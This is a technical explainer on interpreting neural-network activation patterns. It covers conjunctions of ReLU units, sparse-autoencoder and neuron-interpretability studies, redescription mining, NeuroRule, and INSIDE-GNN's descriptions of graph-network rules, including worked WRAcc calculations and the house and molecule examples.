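A single linear boundary can separate the examples from the non-examples only if the smallest convex region around the examples stays clear of the smallest convex region around the non-examples. On the map, the region around the four outer groups is a diamond that contains the centre, so the condition fails. The condition for a conjunction is weaker, because only the non-examples and their limit points have to lie outside the smallest convex region around the examples.

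The limit points matter because the inequality in $w \cdot x + b > 0$ is strict. A unit that is active at a point is also active at all points close enough to it, so if non-examples came arbitrarily close to an example, any unit active at the example would also be active at some of them. This cannot happen in a finite dataset.

Even the weaker condition excludes some simple concepts. A person can easily understand "any group except the centre", but no conjunction of ReLU units can express it without adding an "or", because the region around the four outer groups includes the centre.

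Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training sparse autoencoders on two-dimensional clusters much like these, treating each latent, or dictionary entry, as a unit. They ranked the latents by how well each matched a concept, then took the overlap of the best one, two, three and so on. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, and the overlap of the best seven reached 0.887. In a second type of autoencoder, which keeps only the few strongest latents for each input, F1 rose from 0.441 with one latent to 0.958 with three.

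A concept can require a long conjunction even when it is not surrounded. Zhang and colleagues also tried a cluster at the edge of the data, which one well-placed boundary can separate perfectly. In one autoencoder, no latent had its boundary in the right place. The best single latent scored 0.475, and it took three latents to reach 0.996. The number of units in a pattern therefore depends partly on the concept and partly on which boundaries training happened to produce.

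They also found that when clusters partly overlap, the set of latents that best selects one concept can match a different concept better. They called a concept a "parent" if the latents active on all its examples were also all active on every example of another concept. A "child" lies inside another concept's region and contains no other concept. In ReLU autoencoders, the best match was a different concept for 83% of parents and 2.5% of children. Someone who named a pattern by looking at its support would therefore usually get the parents wrong. The data contained no parent-child relations, so this hierarchy came from where the boundaries lay.

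Zhang and colleagues found the same mismatch outside synthetic data, in a language model. Some overlaps between latents had a clear meaning that neither latent showed alone. Others meant nothing, even though the latents were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

### What the zeros and ones leave out

An activation pattern also omits how strongly each unit is active, but a raw value such as 0.4 means little by itself. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activations ten times larger without changing the network's output. Zero is the only threshold that this kind of rescaling does not affect.

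Comparisons of one unit across different nodes survive the rescaling, however, and binarisation discards these too. The pattern "units 4 and 5" in the toy table holds at node 2 of $G_1$ and node 3 of $G_3$, two graphs that the network puts in different classes:

| Node | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 5 minus unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 2 of $G_1$ (class $c^1$) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Node 3 of $G_3$ (class $c^0$) | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

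A later step in the network could easily tell these nodes apart by subtracting one unit's activation from the other's, but a person reading the pattern cannot, and may look for a property the nodes share when the network is distinguishing between them.

Evidence from a large language model suggests that the strength of a unit's activation matters a great deal. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose units can take negative as well as positive values, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Setting the weakest 92.2% of the examined activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of a unit's influence came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its values.

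These units differ from the ReLU units of a graph network, many of which are exactly zero for a given input, so the percentages do not apply to graph networks, but the same risk does. If a unit is strongly active for one kind of input and faintly active for many others, a threshold at zero treats all of these inputs the same. The unit then looks less specific than it is, and so may any pattern that includes it. Raj and Mileo set a separate threshold for each unit, which could reduce the problem, but they do not choose the thresholds by asking people which ones make the units easiest to understand.

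### Different lists for the same thing

On the map of five groups, units A, B, C and D together pick out the centre, and so do units E and F. The two patterns have no unit in common, and a person can't tell from the lists of units alone that they describe the same data points.

When Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues looked for the molecular fragment that best described each rule in the Mutagen network, several rules had the same fragment. They offer three possible explanations. Several parts of the network may detect the same thing, since neural networks are known to contain a lot of redundancy. The rules may also describe one fragment from different positions. In a carbon-nitrogen bond, for example, one rule could hold at the carbon atom and another at the nitrogen atom. Or the rules may differ in ways that a fragment is too crude to express.

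If the network is redundant, a reader can drop some of the rules without losing much, but if the fragments are too crude, dropping a rule would hide a real distinction. Comparing the nodes that support each rule would help distinguish these cases, since redundant rules should hold at nearly the same nodes, while rules centred on different atoms should hold at neighbouring ones.

One can also give patterns with identical support the same name by adding every unit that is active throughout the support. Zhang and colleagues write this as two operations, where $g(M)$ is the set of inputs that activate all units in $M$, and $f(A)$ is the set of all units that are active on every input in $A$. Applying $g$ and then $f$, written $f(g(M))$, turns any pattern $M$ into the longest pattern with the same support. On the map, both "A, B, C, D" and "E, F" become "A, B, C, D, E, F". This removes the ambiguity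 within one network but makes the list of units longer. INSIDE-GNN does something similar when it merges duplicates.

### Long lists

The house pattern in BA2 has six units. The pattern that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues picked out for the five-node ring has ten: 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 11, 17, 18 and 19. Psychologists usually estimate that a person can keep between four and seven separate items in mind. A reader can leave the numbers on the page, but combining what they stand for is still hard.

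Suppose each unit responds to just two kinds of input. A reader who tries every combination of meanings has 64 to consider for the house pattern and 1,024 for the ring pattern. Most combinations would be impossible, but the reader has to know enough about the units to rule them out.

INSIDE-GNN's description length grows much more slowly, from 4.6 for the house pattern to 7 for the ring pattern. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues did not derive this measure from tests on readers, so it is not evidence about how hard a rule is to understand.

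The geometry gives a reason to expect long patterns. Zhang and colleagues show that when a concept fills a smoothly rounded region in $r$ dimensions, a conjunction of at most $m$ units can approximate it with an error no larger than a constant times

$$m^{-2/(r-1)}$$

Doubling the number of units cuts this limit to a quarter of its previous value in two dimensions, and only to 93% in 20 dimensions. A boundary with flat sides therefore needs very many sides to fit a round region closely in a high-dimensional space. But real concepts may have simpler shapes, and a rough fit is often good enough.

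Large models involve far more units than six or ten. In their test, Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of activations, or 320 units per layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units that had to stay fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more units. An activation rule names only a few of these units, but a full account of what the model uses for a single token would be far too long to read.

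### Unreadable patterns can still be informative

The patterns still carry information about the network's predictions. The decision trees whose only inputs were counts of rule matches agreed with the network on 86% to 98% of test graphs.

The trees seem to have copied the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. On the protein dataset DD, the network classified 69% of the test graphs correctly, while the tree agreed with the network on 86%. If both figures refer to the same graphs, the tree must have repeated the network's wrong answer on at least 17% of them, more than half of the network's errors. The rules therefore reflect this particular network and not just the proteins.

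Decision trees are considered easy to understand because a person can follow each yes-or-no question. In a tree built on hidden-unit activations, a question might be whether more than five nodes in a graph have units 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15 active. A person can follow such questions to the answer without learning anything about the graph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "we do not provide an interpretable model yet".

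Agreement on outputs also doesn't show how the network computes them. The network might use something other than the number of matching nodes that varies along with it.

### Are single units readable after all?

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, challenged the idea that most units are hard to interpret. Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for polysemanticity, some of which came from Cammarata's own earlier work. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata explains the unit that responds to cats and cars as a detector for a V shape found in both.

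Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a unit first detects one thing and during training comes to detect related things also. One unit in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". To someone who saw only the trained unit, these inputs would seem unrelated.

According to the essay, the design of the original network is another reason. Almost none of the units in Inception v1's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata added later architectural improvements but kept the model size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of them were. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit's range) have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.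 A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units interpretable, by its most generous measure.

Better tools, newer models and a change in what counts as one job each explain part of this difference. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a unit for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these belong to the same job is a matter of judgement.

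In work published in November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, gave the argument firmer support. They had AI agents write short descriptions of units, then tested whether another model could use the descriptions to predict when a unit would fire. The model was 95% accurate at telling passages that activate the unit from random text. Random text is an easy comparison, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some units are polysemantic.

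*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates units and what they add to a model's output. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the unit adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, units added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. These results agree with the older observation that units respond to unrelated inputs, and they suggest that researchers were studying units' inputs when they should have been studying their outputs.

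Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it is too optimistic about a field that, by Hilton's estimate, can explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside top models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) had earlier reported that sparse autoencoders could split some polysemantic units in Inception v1's early layers into parts with more specific meanings, which is evidence that those units are mixtures.

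Finding a V shape in both cats and cars afterwards proves little, because almost any two objects have some shape in common, as the jackfruit and the squirrel monkey showed. A better test is to show the unit new pictures, some with a V but no cat or car and some with a cat or car but no visible V. The descriptions by Tigges and colleagues are more convincing than a shared shape because they predict how a unit behaves on text that the describer has not seen.

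If Cammarata is right about most networks, researchers could replace each unit number with a phrase. The house pattern would become six phrases joined by "and", and a reader could try to work out what satisfies all of them. This would work on the map of five groups, where someone who knew that the four units mean "not west", "not east", "not south" and "not north" could conclude that only the centre is left. It would take more effort with ten units, and more still if some of them detect a coherent property that has no everyday name. Zhang and colleagues' framework allows for such properties, because it counts whatever activates a unit as a concept, and a unit is polysemantic only relative to the concepts that people have words for.

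The evidence so far comes from image and language models, and it may not apply to graph networks with 20 units per layer. Cammarata trained versions of the improved image network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smaller versions were still understandable but covered broader categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car. By analogy, a unit in a small molecule network might respond to something as broad as "atom in a ring", and only a conjunction would be specific enough to be interesting. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues propose describing the nodes that support the whole conjunction, which works in either case because it doesn't require knowing what any single unit means.

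## How does a second vocabulary turn a pattern into a description?

The pattern "units 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15 are all active" holds at certain nodes in the BA2 graphs, called its support. Those nodes also have properties that a person can understand, such as how many neighbours they have. Redescription searches for a second description that uses such properties instead of unit numbers and holds at nearly the same nodes.

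A researcher marks every node in the dataset as inside or outside the pattern's support and lists each node's familiar properties. A program then searches for a combination of properties that separates the nodes inside the support from those outside it.

### Two descriptions of the same things

The idea is older than its use on neural networks. Kumar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Turning CARTwheels*, introduced redescription mining as a general way to find groups of things that can be described in more than one vocabulary. They measure how well two descriptions match by the Jaccard index, which is the number of items that satisfy both descriptions divided by the number that satisfy at least one:

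$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

One of their examples compares countries with a defence budget above $30 billion and permanent members of the UN Security Council. Each description covers five countries and three are on both lists, so the index is 3/7, or about 0.43. Replacing the budget with "has a declared nuclear arsenal" raises it to 5/8. To reach 1, they require both the budget and the arsenal in the first description, and exclude countries with a history of communism from the second. Both descriptions then cover only the United States, the United Kingdom and France, so neither still covers its original five countries.

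Galbrun and Miettinen (2018), in *Redescription Mining*, call redescription mining "the art of saying 'that is'". They require the two descriptions to use separate vocabularies, because otherwise one could redescribe "regions with polar bears" as "regions with polar bears and no kangaroos". Unit activations and graph properties share no terms, so this problem does not arise here.

The Jaccard index is $J = F_1/(2 - F_1)$, so it is never higher than F1. Both can be misleading when descriptions are very broad. Two unrelated descriptions that each cover 90% of the items will overlap on about 81% of them and together cover about 99%, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.82 by chance.

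Kumar and colleagues search for both descriptions at once. They grow a decision tree in one vocabulary, grow a second in the other vocabulary to match the first tree's leaves, then fix the second and regrow the first, and keep alternating. The task is simpler when one description is already fixed, as it is with an activation pattern. The lecture slides *redescription mining* point out that finding the other description is then ordinary classification into "in the support" and "not in the support", except that the classifier has to be a readable rule.

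In *A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models*, Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber (2025) apply the two-sided search to neural networks. In a network that predicts the severity of dementia from patients' data, they found a conjunction of activation ranges for three units in the last hidden layer that matches a conjunction of ranges on five clinical measurements, including a memory test score between 23 and 55. Sixteen patients satisfy at least one of the two conjunctions and 12 satisfy both, so the Jaccard index is 0.75. All 16 have a diagnosis of cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease, and most have impairment at an early or late stage. Mihelčić and colleagues conclude that these units, at these activations, mainly help detect impairment.

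The reported probability that two random groups of these sizes would overlap so much is about $8 \times 10^{-13}$. However, this calculation assumes that both descriptions were chosen in advance. In fact, the search could adjust all 16 endpoints of the eight ranges, and only 12 patients satisfy both descriptions. Checking the same ranges on new patients would test the match better.

### An early case: rewriting rules over hidden nodes

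In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) had already translated rules about hidden units into rules about a network's inputs by replacing each hidden unit with the inputs that determine its value.

Lu and colleagues' main example is an artificial dataset of 1,000 people, each with nine attributes, including salary, commission, age and education. A formula involving only age and salary assigns each person to Group A or Group B. They trained a network with four hidden units on these data, then repeatedly removed weak connections and retrained it, stopping before its accuracy fell below 90%. This reduced more than 350 connections to 17 and left three hidden units, which together used only seven inputs.

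Each hidden unit could take any value between −1 and 1. Lu and colleagues grouped similar values together, which left three possible values for unit 1, two for unit 2 and three for unit 3. They could then list all 18 combinations and see which ones the network assigned to Group A. Five did, and three rules covered them. One was:

$$h_2 = 0 \,\wedge\, h_3 = -1 \;\rightarrow\; \text{Group A}$$

At this stage the rule is as unreadable as the house pattern. The next step was to find which inputs produce each value. Unit 2 is 0 when salary is below 100,000 and age is below 40. Unit 3 is −1 either when the person receives no commission or when salary is at least 25,000 and age is at least 60. The second case cannot occur together with the condition for unit 2, because nobody is both under 40 and 60 or older. The rule therefore becomes "salary below 100,000, no commission and age below 40".

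Doing the same for the other rules gave four readable rules in total. In these data, people receive a commission only if they earn less than 75,000, so "no commission" means a salary of at least 75,000. With that in mind, the four rules match the original formula:

| Age | Salary range for Group A in the formula | What the extracted rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50,000 to 100,000 | No commission and salary below 100,000, or salary from 50,000 to 100,000 |
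| 40 to 60 | 75,000 to 125,000 | No commission and salary below 125,000 |
| 60 and over | 25,000 to 75,000 | Some commission and salary of at least 25,000 |

A standard program for extracting rules from decision trees produced 18 rules for the same problem. NeuroRule did less well on a more complicated formula that also involved education. It extracted five rules, and when Lu and colleagues tested them on 10,000 new people, only 78% of those whom one rule placed in Group A belonged there.

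Substitution has an advantage over matching supports, because each step follows from how the network computes its values. But the result explains the pruned network, which may work differently from the original. The method also needs a short definition for every hidden unit. The units here had two, four and five inputs, and a unit with $n$ yes-or-no inputs has up to $2^n$ input combinations to examine. In a three-layer graph network, a unit can depend on every node within three steps, so writing out such definitions is rarely possible. INSIDE-GNN avoids defining each unit by describing the nodes where the whole conjunction holds.

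### Describing a node by its place in the graph

For BA2, whose nodes have no labels, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe each node by four measurements:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Degree | Number of neighbours |
| Clustering coefficient | Share of the pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other |
| Triangles | Number of triangles that include the node |
| Betweenness | Share of the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through this node |

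They also compute the sum and the mean of each measurement over the node's neighbourhood, which gives 12 numbers per node. A description is a conjunction of intervals on these numbers, for example "degree is 2 and the degrees in the neighbourhood sum to at least 7 but less than 8". Any measurement that the description leaves out can take any value. (Interval conditions of this kind can also describe the latents of sparse autoencoders.)

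The result is another conjunction and can have as many terms as the original pattern, but a person can check a term like "degree is 2" by looking at a drawing of the graph.

To find good intervals, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use subgroup discovery, a search for groups in which some target is unusually common. Atzmueller, Bohne and Windler (2024), in *Knowledge-Augmented Explainable and Interpretable Learning for Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis*, give a general formula for how interesting such a group is:

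$$q = n^e\,(t - t_0)$$

Here $n$ is the size of the group, $t$ is the share of the group that has the target property, and $t_0$ is the share in the whole dataset. The exponent $e$ sets how much size matters. Suppose a pattern's support contains 500 of 1,000 nodes. One description covers ten nodes, all in the support, and another covers 480, of which 470 are. With $e = 0$ the first description scores higher, because only purity counts. With $e = 1$ the second scores about 230 and the first scores 5.

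### The score and its limits

INSIDE-GNN uses the version with $e = 1$, divided by the size of the dataset. This is weighted relative accuracy, or WRAcc, which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues take from Lavrač, Flach and Zupan (1999), in *Rule Evaluation Measures*. If $B$ is the pattern's support and $A$ is the set of nodes that satisfy the description, then

$$\mathrm{WRAcc} = P(A)\,\bigl(P(B \mid A) - P(B)\bigr)$$

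where $P$ is a share of all the nodes in the table. Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$\mathrm{WRAcc} = P(A \wedge B) - P(A)\,P(B)$$

This score is the actual overlap between the description and the support, minus the overlap expected if they were unrelated, so an unrelated description scores about zero.

To find the highest and lowest possible scores, let $p$ be the share of nodes in the support. Let $t$ now be the share of those nodes that satisfy the description, and $f$ the share of the other nodes that do. Then $P(A \wedge B) = pt$ and $P(A) = pt + (1-p)f$, so

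$$\mathrm{WRAcc} = pt - p\bigl(pt + (1-p)f\bigr) = p(1-p)(t - f)$$

The difference $t - f$ is 1 for a perfect description, which holds at every node in the support and nowhere else. It is −1 for a description that holds everywhere except in the support. The score therefore lies between $-p(1-p)$ and $p(1-p)$. Since $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, no score can be above 0.25 or below −0.25. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues give the range as −1 to 0.25, but the lower figure should be −0.25.

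Because the formula includes the factor $p(1-p)$, scores for different patterns are comparable only if the patterns hold at the same share of nodes. In the toy table of 21 nodes, the pattern "units 1 and 6" holds at three nodes, so a perfect description would score $\frac{3}{21} \times \frac{18}{21} \approx 0.122$. The pattern "units 2 and 5" holds at two nodes, so its perfect description would score only 0.086. Dividing each score by $p(1-p)$ leaves $t - f$, which is 1 in both cases.

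### From six units to the floor of a house

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues applied this search to the house pattern, which holds in 474 graphs classed as houses and 16 others. The best description had four conditions:

- the node has degree 2
- its clustering coefficient is 0
- it is in no triangle
- the triangle counts in its neighbourhood add up to 1.

The WRAcc was 0.240. Since $p(1-p)$ cannot exceed 0.25, $t - f$ must be at least 0.96. For example, the description might hold at 98% of the nodes in the support and 2% of the others.

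A drawing shows which part of the house this is. The house is a square with a triangle on top, so it has a roof peak, two wall tops and two floor corners. The table gives the values for a house and a five-node ring, neither of which is attached to anything else.

| Node | Degree | Clustering coefficient | Triangles | Triangle counts summed over the node and its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof peak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
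| Wall top | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Floor corner | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ring node | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the floor corners satisfy all four conditions. A floor corner has two neighbours, the other floor corner and a wall top. These neighbours are not linked to each other, and the wall top is in the roof triangle. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also conclude that the rule captures a node on the floor of the house.

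In the dataset, each house is part of a larger graph. If a single edge joins the house to the rest of the graph at the roof peak or a wall top, both floor corners still fit the description. The node at the other end of that edge also fits if it has just one other neighbour, which is in no triangle. If the edge meets a floor corner instead, that corner has degree 3 and no longer fits, but the other one does. So "floor of the house" summarizes the description well, but is not exactly equivalent to it.

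Two of the four conditions are unnecessary, because "degree 2, with a neighbourhood total of 1" implies them. If a node were in a triangle, the other two nodes in that triangle would be too, and the neighbourhood total would be at least 3. A total of 1 therefore implies that the node is in no triangle and, since it has two neighbours, that its clustering coefficient is 0.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues list three other descriptions for the last layer that reduce to the same two conditions, with scores of 0.227, 0.232 and 0.238. All four versions pick out the same nodes, so their scores must differ because of the supports they were matched against or the nodes used for scoring.

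### What a score of 0.24 implies about the data

If the house pattern held at both floor corners in all 490 matching graphs, its support would be 980 of BA2's roughly 25,000 nodes, or 4%. Even a perfect description would then score only 0.038. A score of 0.24 is possible only if the support makes up between 40% and 60% of the table, so Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues probably compared the supporting nodes with a similarly sized sample of other nodes.

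This is a reasonable way to search for a description, but it can make the description look more precise than it is. For example, when a description holds at 98% of supporting nodes and 2% of others, 98% of the nodes it picks out in a balanced sample are in the support. Among all 25,000 nodes, it would pick out 960 correct nodes and 480 wrong ones (2% of the others), so only 67% would be in the support. The real number of wrong matches may be much smaller, but it can't be determined from the published score.

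### A close fit can have little to do with the class

WRAcc measures how well a description matches the support of a pattern, regardless of whether the pattern separates the network's two decisions. The highest score that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report for BA2 is 0.2475, for the description "degree is 3" of a second-layer rule associated with rings. The fit is almost perfect, but houses also have nodes of degree 3, since at least one wall top always has exactly three neighbours if a single edge joins the house to the rest of the graph. It would therefore be a mistake to read "degree is 3" as the network's representation of a ring.

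Another second-layer rule is associated with houses. Its description, "degree is 2, with no triangles in the neighbourhood", scores 0.207. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that the description is not specific to houses. No node of a house fits it, because every node is either in the roof triangle or next to a node that is. The nodes that fit are in rings or in the surrounding graph. The description may be a good account of where the pattern holds, but a reader cannot learn from it what a house looks like.

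A third description, which scores 0.224 for a last-layer rule associated with houses, is closer to the house but still ambiguous. It requires a node that has degree 2 and is in no triangle, with a total degree of 7 over the node and its neighbours. A floor corner fits, since its degree is 2 and its neighbours have degrees 3 and 2. A ring node also fits if it is next to the point where the ring joins the rest of the graph. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use the same total in their description of the ten-unit ring pattern, but they add that no node in the neighbourhood is in a triangle. The third description has no such condition on the neighbourhood, so it fits both shapes.

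### The network may be using something else

A description that fits perfectly on every node in the dataset does not show that the network computes the properties it names. Galbrun and Miettinen give a simple example of why. In European data, the regions with polar bears match the regions where the average temperature in May is between −7.1 and −3.4 °C. Temperature ranges for March, April, September and October fit about equally well, so the fit cannot show which month matters to polar bears, or whether temperature matters to them at all.

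For the house pattern, there is a specific reason to doubt that the network detects triangles. In both a pair of separate triangles and a single ring of six nodes, every node has two neighbours and no label, so all the nodes start with the same vector. A graph convolutional layer then combines three identical vectors at every node, with the same coefficients, so its output is also the same at every node in both graphs. This repeats at each layer, so no unit can be active in the triangles and inactive in the ring.

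The network therefore has no general way to tell whether a node is in a triangle. It can still recognise most houses in BA2, for instance from the degrees of nodes two or three steps away, which differ between a typical house and a typical ring. "Touches one triangle" and "has a certain arrangement of degrees around it" may describe nearly the same nodes in these graphs. They could describe different nodes in other graphs, and the network's predictions would then depend on the degrees.

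Betweenness poses a similar problem. One description of a last-layer ring rule requires a node's betweenness to equal exactly 0.07608695652173914, along with two intervals for its neighbourhood. This number is 21/276, because a graph of 25 nodes has 276 pairs that exclude the node being measured, and the shortest path runs through that node for 21 of them. A ring node next to the point where the ring joins the other 20 nodes has exactly this count, since the shortest paths from the ring node behind it to the joining point and everything beyond run through it.

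It takes some work to get from that decimal to "next to where the ring is attached", even though betweenness is a well-defined and familiar measurement. The network also cannot have computed betweenness, because it depends on the whole graph and a unit in the third layer receives information only from nodes within three steps. If the same ring were attached to 40 nodes instead of 20, the node's betweenness would change and the description would no longer fit, but the pattern could still hold there.

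Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions come only from a dataset built from each pattern's support. They suggest consulting the network itself at this stage to ensure that a description corresponds to the region of activations that the rule covers.

The choice of vocabulary also limits the result. If the best description needs a property outside the 12 measurements, the search returns the closest substitute it can find. Degrees and triangles can distinguish houses from rings but not nitrogen atoms from carbon atoms, so for molecules Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe the supporting nodes with fragments of the graph instead.

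## What do descriptions made of graph fragments show?

A fragment is a small connected graph with labelled nodes, such as a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms. A chemist can read it immediately. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used fragments for their three molecule datasets, Aids, BBBP and Mutagen.

### Searching around the supporting nodes

The positive examples in this search are the ego-graphs of the nodes that support a pattern, with a radius equal to the layer number. With a larger radius, descriptions could include atoms whose labels cannot have reached the unit. The negative examples come from graphs where no node supports the pattern.

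The ego-graph leaves out some of the information a layer receives. A graph convolutional layer scales each neighbour's contribution by that neighbour's degree, so even a layer-1 unit gets some information about how many bonds the neighbouring atoms have. The ego-graph omits most of those bonds.

To find the fragment with the highest WRAcc, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues adapted gSpan, an algorithm that Yan and Han published in 2002. It grows fragments one edge at a time. A fragment cannot occur in more examples than a smaller fragment inside it, so gSpan can abandon a fragment and all its extensions once it becomes too rare. WRAcc is less convenient, because an extra edge can raise the score by excluding mostly negative examples. The search therefore needs an upper bound on the score of every possible extension. If $A$ is the set of examples that contain the current fragment, $B$ the set of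 positive examples, $n$ the number of examples and $m$ the smallest number a fragment may cover (10 in the experiments), the bound is the smaller of

$$P(A)\,\bigl(1 - P(B)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad P(A \wedge B) - \frac{m}{n}\,P(B)$$

The left-hand expression assumes that all currently covered examples are positive. The right-hand one keeps the current positive examples but assumes that the fragment has become as rare as the search allows.

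Suppose there are 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples, and a fragment occurs in 300 positive and 200 negative ones. Its WRAcc is 0.025, and the two expressions give 0.125 and 0.1475. If the search has already found a fragment that scores above 0.125, it can skip this one and all its extensions. The bound is loose, since the best possible extension would keep all 300 positive examples and drop all 200 negative ones, which would score only 0.075. A tighter bound would save time without changing the result.

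### Toxic structures in the mutagenicity network

Mutagen contains 4,337 molecules, of which 2,401 are mutagenic, meaning that they cause genetic mutations. The network classifies 79% of the test molecules correctly. Several of the fragments with a WRAcc above 0.1 belong to toxicophores, which are structures that chemists associate with toxicity:

| Fragment | Toxicophore that contains it |
|---|---|
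| Nitrogen with two hydrogens | Aromatic amine |
| Nitrogen with two oxygens | Aromatic nitro group |
| Six carbons | Bay region or K-region, at the edge of several fused carbon rings |

Neither the network nor the search had access to a list of toxicophores, so the match is a good sign that the rules capture real chemistry. It is not independent confirmation, however, because Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compared their fragments with a catalogue that Kazius, McGuire and Bursi had derived from the same 4,337 molecules and published in 2005.

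The fragments are also less specific than the toxicophores. A nitrogen with two hydrogens occurs in many molecules without an aromatic ring, and six carbons occur in many harmless molecules. Only the atoms have labels in these graphs, so a fragment cannot show whether a bond is single, double or aromatic.

For two rules strongly associated with the mutagenic class, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues later reported best fragments with a WRAcc of 0.12 and 0.14, a looser fit than for the floor of the house in BA2. Since the maximum WRAcc is 0.25, these fragments must be at least 48 and 56 percentage points more common among the positive examples than among the negative ones. A fragment could reach 0.12 by occurring in 70% of the positive examples and 22% of the negative ones. The pattern would then also hold at many nodes that the fragment does not describe.

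### Why several rules get the same fragment

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that rules share a fragment because the network is redundant, because the rules hold at different atoms of the same fragment, or because fragments are too crude to tell the rules apart. Their method gives reasons to expect all three.

INSIDE-GNN removes only some redundancy, because a rule that shares no units with an earlier rule can hold at the same nodes and remain as surprising as before. A chemical group that layer 1 detects can also appear again in the results for layers 2 and 3, which are searched separately.

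The fragment search also ignores position. A fragment counts as present if it occurs anywhere in the ego-graph, so rules centred on different atoms can easily receive the same description. Giving the central atom a special label before the search would distinguish these rules.

Finally, a single fragment can only represent the presence of something, not conditions such as "no oxygen here", "at least two such bonds" or "oxygen or nitrogen". Two rules that differ only in such a condition may have the same best fragment.

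### Comparison with graphs generated for a whole class

XGNN, a method from 2020, does not use the hidden layers. It trains a generator to build graphs that maximize the network's score for a chosen class. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used it to generate 20 graphs for each Mutagen class, with a maximum size of six.

Only one of the 40 graphs occurred inside any molecule in the dataset. For the others, the largest part shared with a real molecule made up 60% of the graph on average. Some could not be drawn on paper without crossing bonds, which is unusual in chemistry. The one realistic graph was a carbon atom with bonds to two other carbons and a hydrogen. It occurs in 21,100 ego-graphs, so it is far too common to be a useful indicator of mutagenicity. INSIDE-GNN found the same fragment for some rules, but with a WRAcc below 0.1.

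The comparison favours INSIDE-GNN because its fragments come from the dataset, so they always pass a test of whether they occur in it. An unrealistic graph with a high class score still provides information about the network, and could reveal a weakness that no real molecule would expose. But it is much less useful to a chemist who wants to know what the network has learned about molecules.

### DISCERN: generating a graph that triggers the rule

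DISCERN, which the same group published in 2022, runs each proposed description through the network, unlike the searches for intervals and fragments. It takes a rule from INSIDE-GNN and tries to build a graph whose central node has activations that match the rule as closely as possible.

This requires a measure of closeness. Let $a_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is in the rule and 0 otherwise, and let $\epsilon_i$ be the unit's activation at the central node, with values above 1 reduced to 1. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tried three measures, two of which are

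$$\mathrm{Cosine} = \frac{\sum_i a_i \epsilon_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \epsilon_i^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{CE} = \sum_i a_i \log \epsilon_i$$

CE stands for cross-entropy. Relative cross-entropy, the remaining measure, subtracts the graph's highest cross-entropy for any other rule, so graphs that trigger this rule in particular score higher.

The toy pattern "units 1 and 6" shows how cosine and cross-entropy differ:

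| Node | Activations | Cosine | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 of $G_1$ | unit 1: 0.1, unit 2: 0.2, unit 6: 0.3 | 0.76 | −3.51 |
| Node 3 of $G_1$ | unit 1: 0.2, unit 2: 0.1, unit 6: 0.2 | 0.94 | −3.22 |
| Node 2 of $G_2$ | unit 1: 0.1, unit 3: 0.1, unit 5: 0.1, unit 6: 0.4 | 0.81 | −3.22 |

Cross-entropy gives the last two nodes the same score because it ignores units outside the rule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues write that their measures penalise activity in such units, but cross-entropy does not. Cosine does, but it can stay high when one of the rule's units is inactive. If a graph activates five units of a six-unit rule equally and no other units, its cosine is still 0.91, while its cross-entropy is minus infinity.

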